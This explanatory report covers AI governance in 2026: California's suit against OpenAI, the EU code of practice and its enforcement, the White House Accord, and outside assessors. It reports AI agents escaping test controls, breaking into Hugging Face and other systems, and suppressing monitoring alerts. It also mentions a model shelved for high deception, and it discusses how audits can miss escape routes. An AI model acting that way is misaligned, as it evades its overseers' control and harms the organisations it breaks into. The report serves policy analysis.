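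Bonta wants the court to order safer practices and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as a violation, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The penalty could be far larger if the court counted every person OpenAI misled. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than a penalty of either size.

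The case rests partly on OpenAI's public statements. Bonta calls the company's promises about safety and security deceptive, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). His office says OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict controls and constant oversight, while the company missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). The alleged violations include misleading statements to consumers and the public, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

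For the fraud part of the unfair competition claim, California has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public. It does not have to show that OpenAI owed anyone constant oversight, so the claim does not directly enforce a voluntary commitment. A company that had said nothing about oversight would not face the fraud part, though it could still face the others. The law therefore gives companies a reason to keep specific promises, but also to make vaguer ones.

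News reports on the suit mention neither the White House commitments nor a claim under SB 53. One reason for leaving out SB 53 may be its narrow definition of an incident, since nobody has reported that the attack injured anyone. Bonta also had an earlier agreement with OpenAI. When he allowed the company to restructure in October 2025, his office said it had secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). The agreement was binding and required an internal committee to review the safety of each model, according to a Politico report relayed by Shopifreaks (*California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Such a committee may have worked as promised and still failed to prevent the attack.

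OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI developer had identified. He also pointed to OpenAI's technical report, an independent report and stronger safeguards. If other developers have similar problems, that may help OpenAI argue that its precautions were reasonable by industry standards. It would not rebut the charge of deception, because other developers' failures do not make OpenAI's own assurances true. No court has ruled on any of the claims.

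The state is also using OpenAI's disclosures against it. The complaint cites the company's October report that its agents could suppress monitoring alerts, and a later paper finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers may conclude that they should publish less. But the state also accuses OpenAI of withholding information. According to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*, the company had promised in September to err on the side of transparency about such incidents. The state says in its complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with a "smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

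## The European code of practice for general-purpose AI

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow a framework they write themselves. The European Union's AI Act sets the duties directly, and a code of practice written by independent experts describes how companies can meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties apply whether or not a company signs.

### Legal duties behind a voluntary code

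Article 53 of the Act requires nearly every provider of a general-purpose model to document the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 also requires providers of the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk", to evaluate the models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. By default, the systemic-risk category covers any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53.

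The code follows the same division, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Its transparency and copyright chapters correspond to Article 53, and its safety and security chapter corresponds to Article 55. The Commission, which is the EU's executive, and the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, have confirmed that following the code is an adequate way to show compliance.

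Suppose a company develops a model that might help criminals attack computer networks. Article 55 requires the company to assess and reduce that risk but gives little detail about how. If the company has signed the code, it can follow the steps in the safety chapter. If not, it must devise its own method and convince the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, that the method is good enough.

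The Commission promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. It must also take commitments made under a code into account when it sets a fine. The Act gave the Commission some bargaining power too, because it could have issued its own common rules if the code had been late or inadequate. The White House had no AI law to fall back on when it negotiated with companies in 2023.

### How experts drafted it

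Drafting began on 30 September 2024 with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 participants, including model providers, other businesses, civil society groups and academics, according to Agence Europe's *EU AI Office launches work on its code of practice*. The AI Office had appointed thirteen independent experts to chair four working groups and write the text. Yoshua Bengio, who had endorsed the 2024 letter on the right to warn, chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk.

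The chairs published a first draft on 14 November 2024, after receiving nearly 430 written submissions, and a second on 19 December. They wrote in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that, because of the short interval, they had mainly clarified the text and added essential details. A third draft followed in March 2025. Participants could comment at meetings or in writing, usually within two weeks. The final code was published on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the deadline in the Act.

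Model providers also had their own meetings, called Provider Workshops, which the Commission mentioned in its announcement of the second draft (2024). Under Article 56 of the Act, the AI Office may invite providers to participate in drawing up a code, whereas civil society groups and academics "may support the process".

This arrangement gave the companies less control than they had over the White House text, because the experts could include measures the companies opposed. But the experts also needed companies to sign, so they had reason to avoid measures that would drive the largest ones away.

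### The dispute over access

In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence, published an investigation based on interviews and lobbying papers. They concluded that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting of the code and had weakened its rules for advanced AI (Euronews, 2025). The companies they named included Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI (CADE, *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code*). Corporate Europe Observatory's account of the findings, *Coded for Privileged Access*, quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach".

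The two groups then prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. They alleged that consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest, according to Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (2025). The groups also said the Commission had not responded to them, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025). The chairs had defended the process before the April report appeared, describing themselves in the third draft (2025) as independent and saying they were trying to make the process as transparent and accessible as possible. Their statement did not address whether providers should have separate meetings.

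The complaints continued until the end. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (30 June 2025), Paul Nemitz, a long-serving Commission official, and Amin Oueslati accused the Commission of giving a few leading US companies privileged access as the drafting neared its close.

The Commission's announcements confirm that providers had separate meetings. The meetings had a reasonable justification, since only the companies knew in detail how they trained and tested their models, and the experts needed to find out which measures were workable. But a company could also use such a meeting to argue for a weaker measure when no critic was there to answer. It is harder to show how far such arguments changed the text, because Meta's paper shows only what Meta wanted, and the companies had other ways to apply pressure. For example, the US government's mission to the EU wrote to the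 Commission opposing the code.

### What happened to discrimination

The drafts differed noticeably in how they treated discrimination by AI systems. The first draft listed six systemic risks:

- cyberattacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- automated AI research
- persuasion and manipulation
- large-scale discrimination

By the third draft, discrimination and harm to privacy were on a separate list of risks that companies could choose whether to consider. The Center for Democracy & Technology, which had also commented on the White House commitments, objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). It argued that the chairs had interpreted the Act too narrowly by counting a risk as systemic only if the capabilities of the most advanced models caused it. On that interpretation, the risk that a model helps design a weapon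 is systemic because weaker models can't do so, but the risk that a model screens job applicants unfairly may not be, because weaker models can be unfair too. The group pointed out that the Act's preamble mentions harmful bias and privacy.

Members of the European Parliament also protested, warning that discriminatory models could disrupt Europe's economy and democracy. They asked Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, to reject the code "if necessary", according to ANSA (2025). The Commission could have done so, because it had the power to write common rules instead.

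The final text is a compromise. Signatories must always assess four risks: cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They must also consider broader categories, including threats to fundamental rights, and identify any other systemic risks their model poses. Considering discrimination is therefore compulsory again, but a company can conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind. When enforcement began, the Commission included threats to fundamental rights among the dangers that providers of the most advanced models must address, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

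Rights groups and members of the European Parliament had pressed for discrimination to be restored to the list of risks. Who wanted it removed is less clear. Meta had attacked the second draft shortly before the change, but the chairs may have made it because of how they interpreted the Act, without any lobbying. The final list of four risks also omits automated AI research, which more than a thousand AI company employees warned about a year later in *Pacing the Frontier*.

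### Who signed and who refused

The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole code and one that signed a single chapter. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the best-known Chinese developers, are not on the list.

| Position | Companies | Reasons they gave |
|---|---|---|
| Signed everything | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and 15 others | Anthropic said the code advanced transparency, safety and accountability; Google signed but worried that it could slow AI development in Europe |
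| Signed only the chapter on safety and security | xAI | It supported AI safety but considered the copyright chapter an overreach |
| Refused | Meta | It said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act |

Meta had signed the White House commitments, and xAI had not. One possible explanation is that signing the European code's safety chapter added less to xAI's obligations, since it would have had to manage the same risks in Europe anyway, whereas it could avoid the White House promises by not signing. Meta may have objected more to an official reading of its legal duties than to a general pledge.

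Signing the code did not guarantee that a provider would cooperate. By March 2026, the Act's duties had applied for more than seven months, but the Commission could not yet enforce them. An official said that month that larger providers had been hesitant to share information, including the summary of training data that the Act requires. Some smaller providers had been more forthcoming, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*.

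### Advocates turn to enforcement

Industry groups mostly found the final code too restrictive, while civil society groups and safety advocates thought the drafters had deferred too much to the companies, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation* reported that Brando Benifei and Michael McNamara, two members of the European Parliament who led its work on implementing the Act, welcomed the code as a first step.

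By the summer of 2026, advocates were putting more effort into how the Commission would enforce the rules. Researchers and civil society groups wrote to its leaders before enforcement began, asking them to use their new powers "with confidence and resolve". One of the groups was SaferAI, founded by Simeon Campos, the early critic of scaling policies. Its policy lead, Chloé Touzet, expected the first three to six months to "set the tone for years", according to Joana Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. She wanted the request on record before the Commission's first decisions so that nobody could treat it as criticism after the fact.

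In November three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent another open letter to EU leaders, with Stuart Russell among its supporters. They wanted the Commission to follow its requests for information with model evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. They also objected that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to develop the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). This is a fair criticism of both the code and the Act, because a detailed method for assessing risk does not help much if the regulator cannot tell whether a company followed it properly.

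### What changed on 2 August 2026

The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but during the first year the AI Office could only ask for cooperation. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model for testing and require a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

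The AI Office planned to start with technical discussions with providers rather than fines. In a published answer about its enforcement powers, the Commission called these discussions its "first tool of choice" and expected to intensify them. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam predicted that orders to correct a problem would outnumber major fines in the first year. He thought an order to stop using a system until its provider proved compliance could hurt more than a fine (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026).

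The office also has limited staff for such technical work. Before enforcement began, 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety, as Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe.

Company insiders such as engineers, contractors and compliance staff can now report a provider to the AI Office and answer follow-up questions through an anonymous inbox. The signatories of the 2024 letter on the right to warn had asked companies to provide a similar channel, but the regulator runs this one. People outside the companies can use a separate complaints tool, but they must identify themselves and cannot use it to report breaches of the duties on general-purpose models.

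### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set asked developers of advanced models about security, independent external evaluations and how they monitor models after release. Virkkunen said it went to about ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese firms, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The other set concerned copyright and training data. Virkkunen said it went to about 20 recipients, while Mondaq counted more than 30.

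The questions about external evaluations concern one of the code's more flexible provisions. Signatories must have independent outsiders evaluate their most advanced models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator after a proper search. A company could easily interpret "qualified" to suit itself. Virkkunen said the Commission had sent companies guidance on how to conduct an external evaluation because judging such models now takes great expertise and enough time. The AI Office has also held a workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence and asked experts for advice on embedded evaluations.

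A provider that gives the AI Office incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine. If the information is insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model itself.

### The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents soon tested the new powers. So did three cases in which Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. Both companies told the Commission about the incidents before they became public, according to officials cited in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The companies also handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report relayed in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

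The Commission also asked both companies how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, as Uuk reported. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

The Act generally exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that the incidents fall outside the Act because they happened during tests. But Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from developing, selling or using a model. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Much may depend on whether each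 model was already on sale when it was tested. If the exemption covers the tests, the Commission may be unable to punish some of the most serious failures so far, even though the code addresses loss of control.

By early December the Commission had not fined either company. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who said the Commission was planning to open formal proceedings against both that month, or in January if the decision slipped. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Formal proceedings could worsen relations with President Trump, who has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

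## The 2026 White House Accord

The White House invited OpenAI and Anthropic to lunch while European officials were questioning both companies about their runaway agents. At the lunch, on 29 September 2026, President Trump and six executives agreed on the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a document committing each company to internal controls, outside checks and board oversight. The White House published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's preferred term for AI. The document is about 300 words long and sets no penalties or timetable.

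### Five days from dinner to signature

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta came up with the accord and circulated the draft, according to Semafor and Politico reports published the next day. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea to a conversation between Zuckerberg and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House. They sat next to each other at a state dinner for China's President Xi on 24 September and discussed concerns about AI regulation, according to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact With Trump* (2026). Johnson had already called for voluntary commitments while other members of Congress were proposing mandatory ones. Zuckerberg then worked out principles with Jensen Huang of Nvidia and sent a draft to other executives before the lunch, and Huang helped win them over.

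This account rests on unnamed sources, which Stan (2026) counted in *'This is a start'*. Semafor had one source familiar with the matter and two who confirmed the story. Politico had five people familiar with the meeting, who described Zuckerberg as the chief architect, but only two of them said that Huang and administration officials had helped to shape the text. The two newsrooms may have spoken to some of the same people. Meta declined to comment, but Zuckerberg explained the accord to reporters outside the White House, which fits this account. His leading role seems fairly well established. The officials' role is much less certain, and nobody has said which words they changed.

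Before he started drafting the accord, Zuckerberg opposed a proposal for an independent AI regulator in an August phone call with Trump, according to a Politico report relayed in 24h's *Dấu ấn Mark Zuckerberg trong thỏa thuận AI của Nhà Trắng*. He also believes that each developer should set its own pace, and Huang has rejected calls for a pause. The two executives who did most to produce the accord were therefore among the signatories least interested in slowing down.

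The published accounts of the drafting mention executives, the Speaker and administration officials, but no safety advocates or outside assessors, and news reports named none among the guests. A company may have consulted one privately, and the executives may have consulted their own safety researchers, but five days left little time for either. Common Dreams (2026) reported that Yvette Clarke, a Democratic member of Congress, complained of "another closed-door meeting". Critics made the same complaint about the Biden administration's talks in 2023, but those lasted about two months, and officials at least met civil society leaders during that time.

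### Who signed and who only came to lunch

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Elon Musk for xAI and Greg Brockman for OpenAI, alongside Zuckerberg, Huang and Trump. Sam Altman was speaking at OpenAI's developer conference that day.

Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang calls data centers 'superintelligence factories'* also lists Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Lisa Su of AMD and Alex Karp of Palantir among the guests, and The New Indian Express' *Trump’s AI summit* adds Hock Tan of Broadcom. None of the five signed. AMD and Broadcom are chip companies, so they had less reason to sign a text about training frontier models, although Nvidia did. It is harder to explain why Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, because both had signed the 2023 commitments and the European code of practice.

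xAI and Meta moved the opposite way. xAI never joined the 2023 commitments but signed the accord, and Meta refused the European code but drafted the accord. Meta may have been more willing to accept terms it had written, or the terms may have been undemanding enough for everyone to accept.

### What the companies promised

No part of the accord has all five features of a checkable promise (a specific act, a date, a named checker, publication and a consequence). Most parts only describe an act, and do so loosely. The wording below comes from The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, which quotes most of the document.

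| Part of the accord | What an outsider could check | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls to monitor models and keep them from hacking | Whether a model has broken into another system, if someone discloses it | A list of controls, a standard for "robust", a duty to disclose |
| An empowered internal team to make sure the controls work | Whether the company identifies such a team | The team's powers, and who can overrule it |
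| An independent external auditor or evaluator | Whether the company has hired one, if it says so | A test of independence, rights of access, publication |
| An independent board committee to receive reports and see that problems are fixed | Whether the committee exists and who sits on it | How often it meets, and whether it can stop a release |
| Regular meetings on standards and best practices | Very little, unless the companies publish what they agree | How often they meet, and whether outsiders may attend |
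| Possible codification later | Nothing, because nobody promises it | Who would propose a law, and when |

The first layer contains the boldest promise: each company must keep its models from hacking, or from getting into other technical systems "in unintended ways". Because this is a promise about results, a single break-in would be evidence against a company. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the clause matters because developers now connect models to software tools and other computer systems. But outsiders can see only failures that somebody reports. Axios had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, but the accord does not require them to publish any.

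The second layer has the same weakness as the 2023 promise to empower trust and safety teams. Wang and colleagues had to decide for themselves what "empowering" meant before they could score that promise.

Under the third layer, an outsider assesses whether a company's controls "are operating as intended". This is narrower than assessing whether the controls are good enough. Suppose an auditor confirms that a company's filter blocks its agents from unapproved websites and that its alarm goes off when an agent looks for passwords. If an agent then escapes by a route that neither control covers, the auditor's favourable report was still accurate. A stricter auditor might argue that the missing control is also a fault, because the company intended to prevent escapes. The wording allows both interpretations, and the company chooses the auditor. The accord also sets no common testing method, so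 two companies could announce successful audits that measured different things.

Sanger wrote that the companies had also committed to embedding outside experts with the power to blow the whistle, and considered this an advance on 2023. The accord contains no such promise, and an auditor who visited once a year could satisfy its terms. Amodei and Altman had separately promised embedded assessors about two weeks earlier, which may explain the confusion.

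The fourth layer is probably the easiest to verify, because publicly traded companies normally disclose their board committees. It may add little at OpenAI, whose 2025 agreement with California already required a committee to review the safety of its models.

None of the four layers requires a company to delay or withdraw a dangerous model. The closest requirement is that companies see that any issues "are remediated", and each company decides when that has happened. In the days before the lunch, OpenAI had shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it showed high levels of deception. "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," said Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems. The decision shows that a developer will sometimes accept that trade-off voluntarily. But another developer could comply with the accord and still release a similar model after its own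 team, auditor and board committee had reviewed it.

The accord states, "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." This is a retreat from the 2023 text, which described itself as a first step towards binding obligations. Advocates can still show legislators that six company chiefs signed a statement that a law might be sensible. The companies also say they will carry out the measures whether or not a law requires them, which makes it harder for them to complain later that such a law would be unworkable. However, "these steps" refers to the four layers, so a law based on the sentence could require an audit and a committee without giving anybody the power to stop a release.

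### What the signatories had asked for earlier

Amodei had proposed much more in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September. He wanted companies to accept embedded assessors, coordinate on the pace of development, and seek cooperation between countries. The assessors would have "employee-like access" and would "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments", as quoted in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Anthropic committed on its own to accept assessors, but the other two steps need rivals and governments to agree.

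The steps support one another. A company that slows down falls behind unless its rivals slow down too, and it has little reason to trust their word. Assessors with access to computing records and internal plans could tell each company whether the others were complying. Without assessors, an agreement on pace would depend on companies reporting honestly on themselves.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had made another proposal in July, for a US-led standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation, supervised by a government agency, that writes rules for American stockbrokers and can fine or expel those who break them. Hassabis argued that frontier models needed a new "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous" approach to testing. By mid-September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced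 models before release, according to a CNN report that Rubio-Licht cites. Those talks had started before that month's public alarm about AI.

In August, Zuckerberg had objected to a regulator modeled on FINRA. Under the accord, which he drafted, companies meet to set standards, and no separate body applies them.

| Earlier proposal | Who would do the checking | Nearest equivalent in the accord |
|---|---|---|
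| Embedded assessors (Amodei) | Outsiders working inside the company | An external auditor or evaluator, with no stated access |
| Coordination on pace (Amodei) | Not settled, though embedded assessors could help | None |
| A standards body (Hassabis) | An organisation that tests models before release | Regular meetings between the companies |
| Mutual testing (Musk) | Rival developers, including several Chinese ones | None |

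The accord gives no company the right to inspect another, although Trump told reporters that the companies were "really going to be policing each other". Under Musk's plan, they would have done so.

Two weeks before the lunch, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology had warned that outside testers cannot change a company's behaviour by themselves. She wanted standards for measurement, a way to tell relevant outsiders about failed checks, a duty to fix the problems, and clear responsibilities. Otherwise, the evaluations could become "a checkbox exercise". The accord partly addresses three of these, with meetings on standards, a promise to fix problems, and separate jobs for the internal team, the auditor and the board. But the auditor reports to the company's board, and the accord doesn't require anyone to tell customers, officials or the public when a check fails.

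Signing did not cancel Amodei and Altman's earlier promises, and Amodei stressed to reporters that the accord was only "a start", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The outside audit may also be a bigger change for Meta and Nvidia, which had not joined the promise of embedded assessors. But signing hurt Amodei politically, because Trump could now describe "a lot of commonality" among the executives, including the best-known advocate of slowing down, and present their agreement as proof that the industry could govern itself.

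### Federal testing under the June order

The accord leaves out the federal government's own tests, which are also voluntary for companies. On 5 May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (formerly the AI Safety Institute) reached agreements with several leading developers that give it access to models before release. Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, made this kind of review more formal. The review covers what the order calls "covered frontier models", according to PPC Land (2026), which describes the policy as "a full circle" because Trump had revoked Biden's testing requirement 17 months earlier.

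Companies influenced the order at more than one stage. The administration shelved an earlier draft after White House officials and people in the industry raised concerns about its effect on innovation, according to a summary by the accounting firm EY. When Trump signed a milder version, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each welcomed it as an important step, Fortune (2026) reported. EY's summary does not name those who objected to the draft, so it is unclear whether these three companies were among them. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, also welcomed the policy but had criticisms.

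The government does not appear to have published the framework for these reviews. It makes sense to keep test questions about weapons or cyberattacks secret, because publishing them would help developers prepare their models for the test and might help attackers too. But officials could publish the procedure without revealing any questions, including how long a review lasts, which categories of danger they test for and what they do when they find a danger. Until they do, the public cannot tell whether a company that has "completed" federal review passed a demanding examination or merely handed over a model.

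Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said in response to the order that safety frameworks should develop "through democratic institutions, informed by technical expertise and broad stakeholder input". Less than four months later, OpenAI signed a framework that a rival's chief executive had drafted within a week.

### Was the accord a step forward?

David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, defended the accord most strongly. He wrote that the companies were accepting responsibility for developing their products safely, and that this was "far better than waiting years for some international agreement that would probably never happen". He has a point about treaties, since Xi's visit the week before had produced only a plan for American and Chinese experts to start talking about safety. But Congress could have passed a domestic law instead, although an attempt in the Senate failed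 on the day of the lunch.

In a post quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), Zuckerberg more modestly called it "a significant positive step" that the leaders of every major American lab had committed to controls and several layers of review. "Every" is a slight overstatement because the list omits Microsoft and Amazon, but it includes xAI, which had stayed out before. Zuckerberg and Amodei both called the accord "a start", but they probably meant different things, since Amodei wanted coordinated limits on development and Zuckerberg did not.

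Some supporters outside the companies were more cautious. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) judged the accord positive in many ways but thought that other questions about governing frontier AI remained unanswered. He writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and sees the accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation. A reader who wants legislation could accept most of that description and still judge the accord negatively.

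Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster". Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under Biden, said that big technology companies' efforts to regulate themselves had been "a proven failure" and asked Congress to act, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). Mitch Jones of Food & Water Action, a group that campaigns against data centres, compared the industry to an arsonist applying to be a firefighter. Jones would still object to a much better accord, because he wants a halt to the largest data centres. Warren and Khan might drop their objections if the improvements were made law.

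Sanger argued against self-regulation in more detail, pointing out that drug companies cannot approve their own medicines and Boeing cannot certify its own aircraft. He also argued that layered warning systems like those in the accord had already failed, since companies discovered nearly all the recent incidents after they had happened. This is the strongest objection to the four layers, though it applies to some more than others. The failures were mainly in companies' internal monitoring, which companies promise again in the first layer. An outside auditor might have noticed weak controls sooner, but only if it had enough access and had been asked to look for gaps.

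Another objection is that the accord changed little. According to Sanger, many of the executives at the lunch were already taking the steps it describes. If so, the accord's main value would be making those steps harder to abandon. That would require someone to notice when a company abandons one, and the company to face consequences for it.

### Could the FTC punish a broken promise?

Asked whether the accord was binding, Trump replied, "I think it's morally binding." The accord may also have some legal force, because the FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, and publicly promising an independent audit and then skipping it may count as deception.

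National Law Review's *Caught in the Middle* (2026) sets out the commission's test. A statement, omission or practice must be likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, and it must be material, which roughly means that it could affect the consumer's choice. Half-truths and implied claims can count.

A developer might tell hospitals that its safety controls have passed the independent assessment described in the accord when it has never hired an assessor. If a hospital worried about patient data bought the product partly because of this claim, the FTC would have a good case, because the claim was false and specific, a reasonable buyer would believe it, and it affected the purchase. As with California's fraud claim against OpenAI, the case would rest on what the company said, not on any duty to hire an assessor.

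The case would be much weaker if the developer had audited its controls and one of its agents had still broken into another company. The developer could say that its controls were "robust" but not perfect. The FTC would then have to show what a reasonable customer understood by "robust", which the accord doesn't define. The signatories say that the four layers will give customers and the public confidence in the technology, which would help the FTC show who was misled. But the accord was released after a White House lunch, and the FTC could more easily rely on something a company told its own customers.

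The commission has already taken a broad view of its powers over AI. In a policy statement proposed in July 2026, it argued that people expect AI systems to aim for accurate answers, and that a company may deceive them by secretly steering answers towards other goals. If an unstated expectation can support a case, an explicit safety promise should be at least as good a basis. But the proposal targeted companies that alter their models to comply with state laws, a practice this administration opposes, so the commission might not be as keen to enforce a safety pledge.

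Political priorities also limit what the FTC might do. In its AI Action Plan, the administration told the FTC to review its existing investigations for theories that unduly burden AI innovation. Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* describes the result as a dual approach, in which the commission has cut back on cases about what AI products can do but still pursues false claims about them. A case over an invented audit would fit that approach, but one arguing that a company should have had better controls probably would not.

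On 30 September, the day after the lunch, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry had been under way for weeks, so the accord did not prompt it. Some signatories therefore made new public promises to customers while the agency that polices such promises was already investigating those companies.

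### Meetings between rivals

The companies also promised to meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. Agreements between competitors draw scrutiny under American antitrust law because companies can use them to raise prices, restrict supply or keep out newcomers. If all six adopt the same method for testing whether an agent can escape, customers can compare the results and the companies can still compete on everything else. But an agreement not to release more powerful models before June would restrict supply, even if the reason was safety. A testing standard could also harm competition if only the largest developers could afford to meet it.

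The accord stays mostly on the safer side of this line, since it mentions standards but no limits on development. Amodei's proposal to coordinate the pace of development would cross it more clearly, and companies have asked for antitrust exemptions so they can agree to such limits. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, questioned the sincerity of companies that ask Washington for more safety regulation while seeking those exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

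His suspicion is understandable, because companies could use a safety exemption as cover for a cartel. But the two requests are compatible. A company that expects Congress to take years may want permission to agree on limits with its rivals in the meantime. Legislators could test its sincerity by attaching conditions to the exemption, such as letting companies discuss only specified safety limits, requiring officials to attend, and setting an end date. Trump's signature on the accord sets no such conditions and does not change the antitrust statutes. It may reassure the companies that his administration welcomes their meetings, but a later administration could take a different view.

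### After the signing

At the lunch, Trump proposed a ten-member board to oversee AI safety but named no members. The first clear additions to the accord came more than two months later, when the White House announced the year-end deadline for hiring an auditor and the January target for a board review. The hiring deadline gives outsiders a specific act and date to watch for, but they still have to rely on each company to say whom it hired and what the auditor may see.

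The accord also had no clause for assessors to cite when, in the days after the signing, Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly sought control over what the assessors could publish. OpenAI's later contracts with assessors go further than the accord requires, but they came from Altman's separate promise in September. A company that made no such promise could meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor that publishes nothing.

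## Outside assessors inside OpenAI and Anthropic

Before they signed the White House Accord, which provides for an external auditor, Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to go further. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged to admit embedded assessors who would publish their key findings "without editorial control". KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Sam Altman matched the pledge the same day. Both men promised "employee-like access", a phrase that NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes from Altman's post.

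The phrase "employee-like access" doesn't specify which employee. A safety researcher may read training code that a sales manager never sees, and few people in a large AI company see everything. An assessor with a sales manager's permissions would technically have the promised access but learn very little. The contracts therefore mattered more than the pledges, and the two companies signed very different contracts.

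### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had brought in six METR employees. They have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment (making models act as people intend), according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which cites a TechCrunch report.

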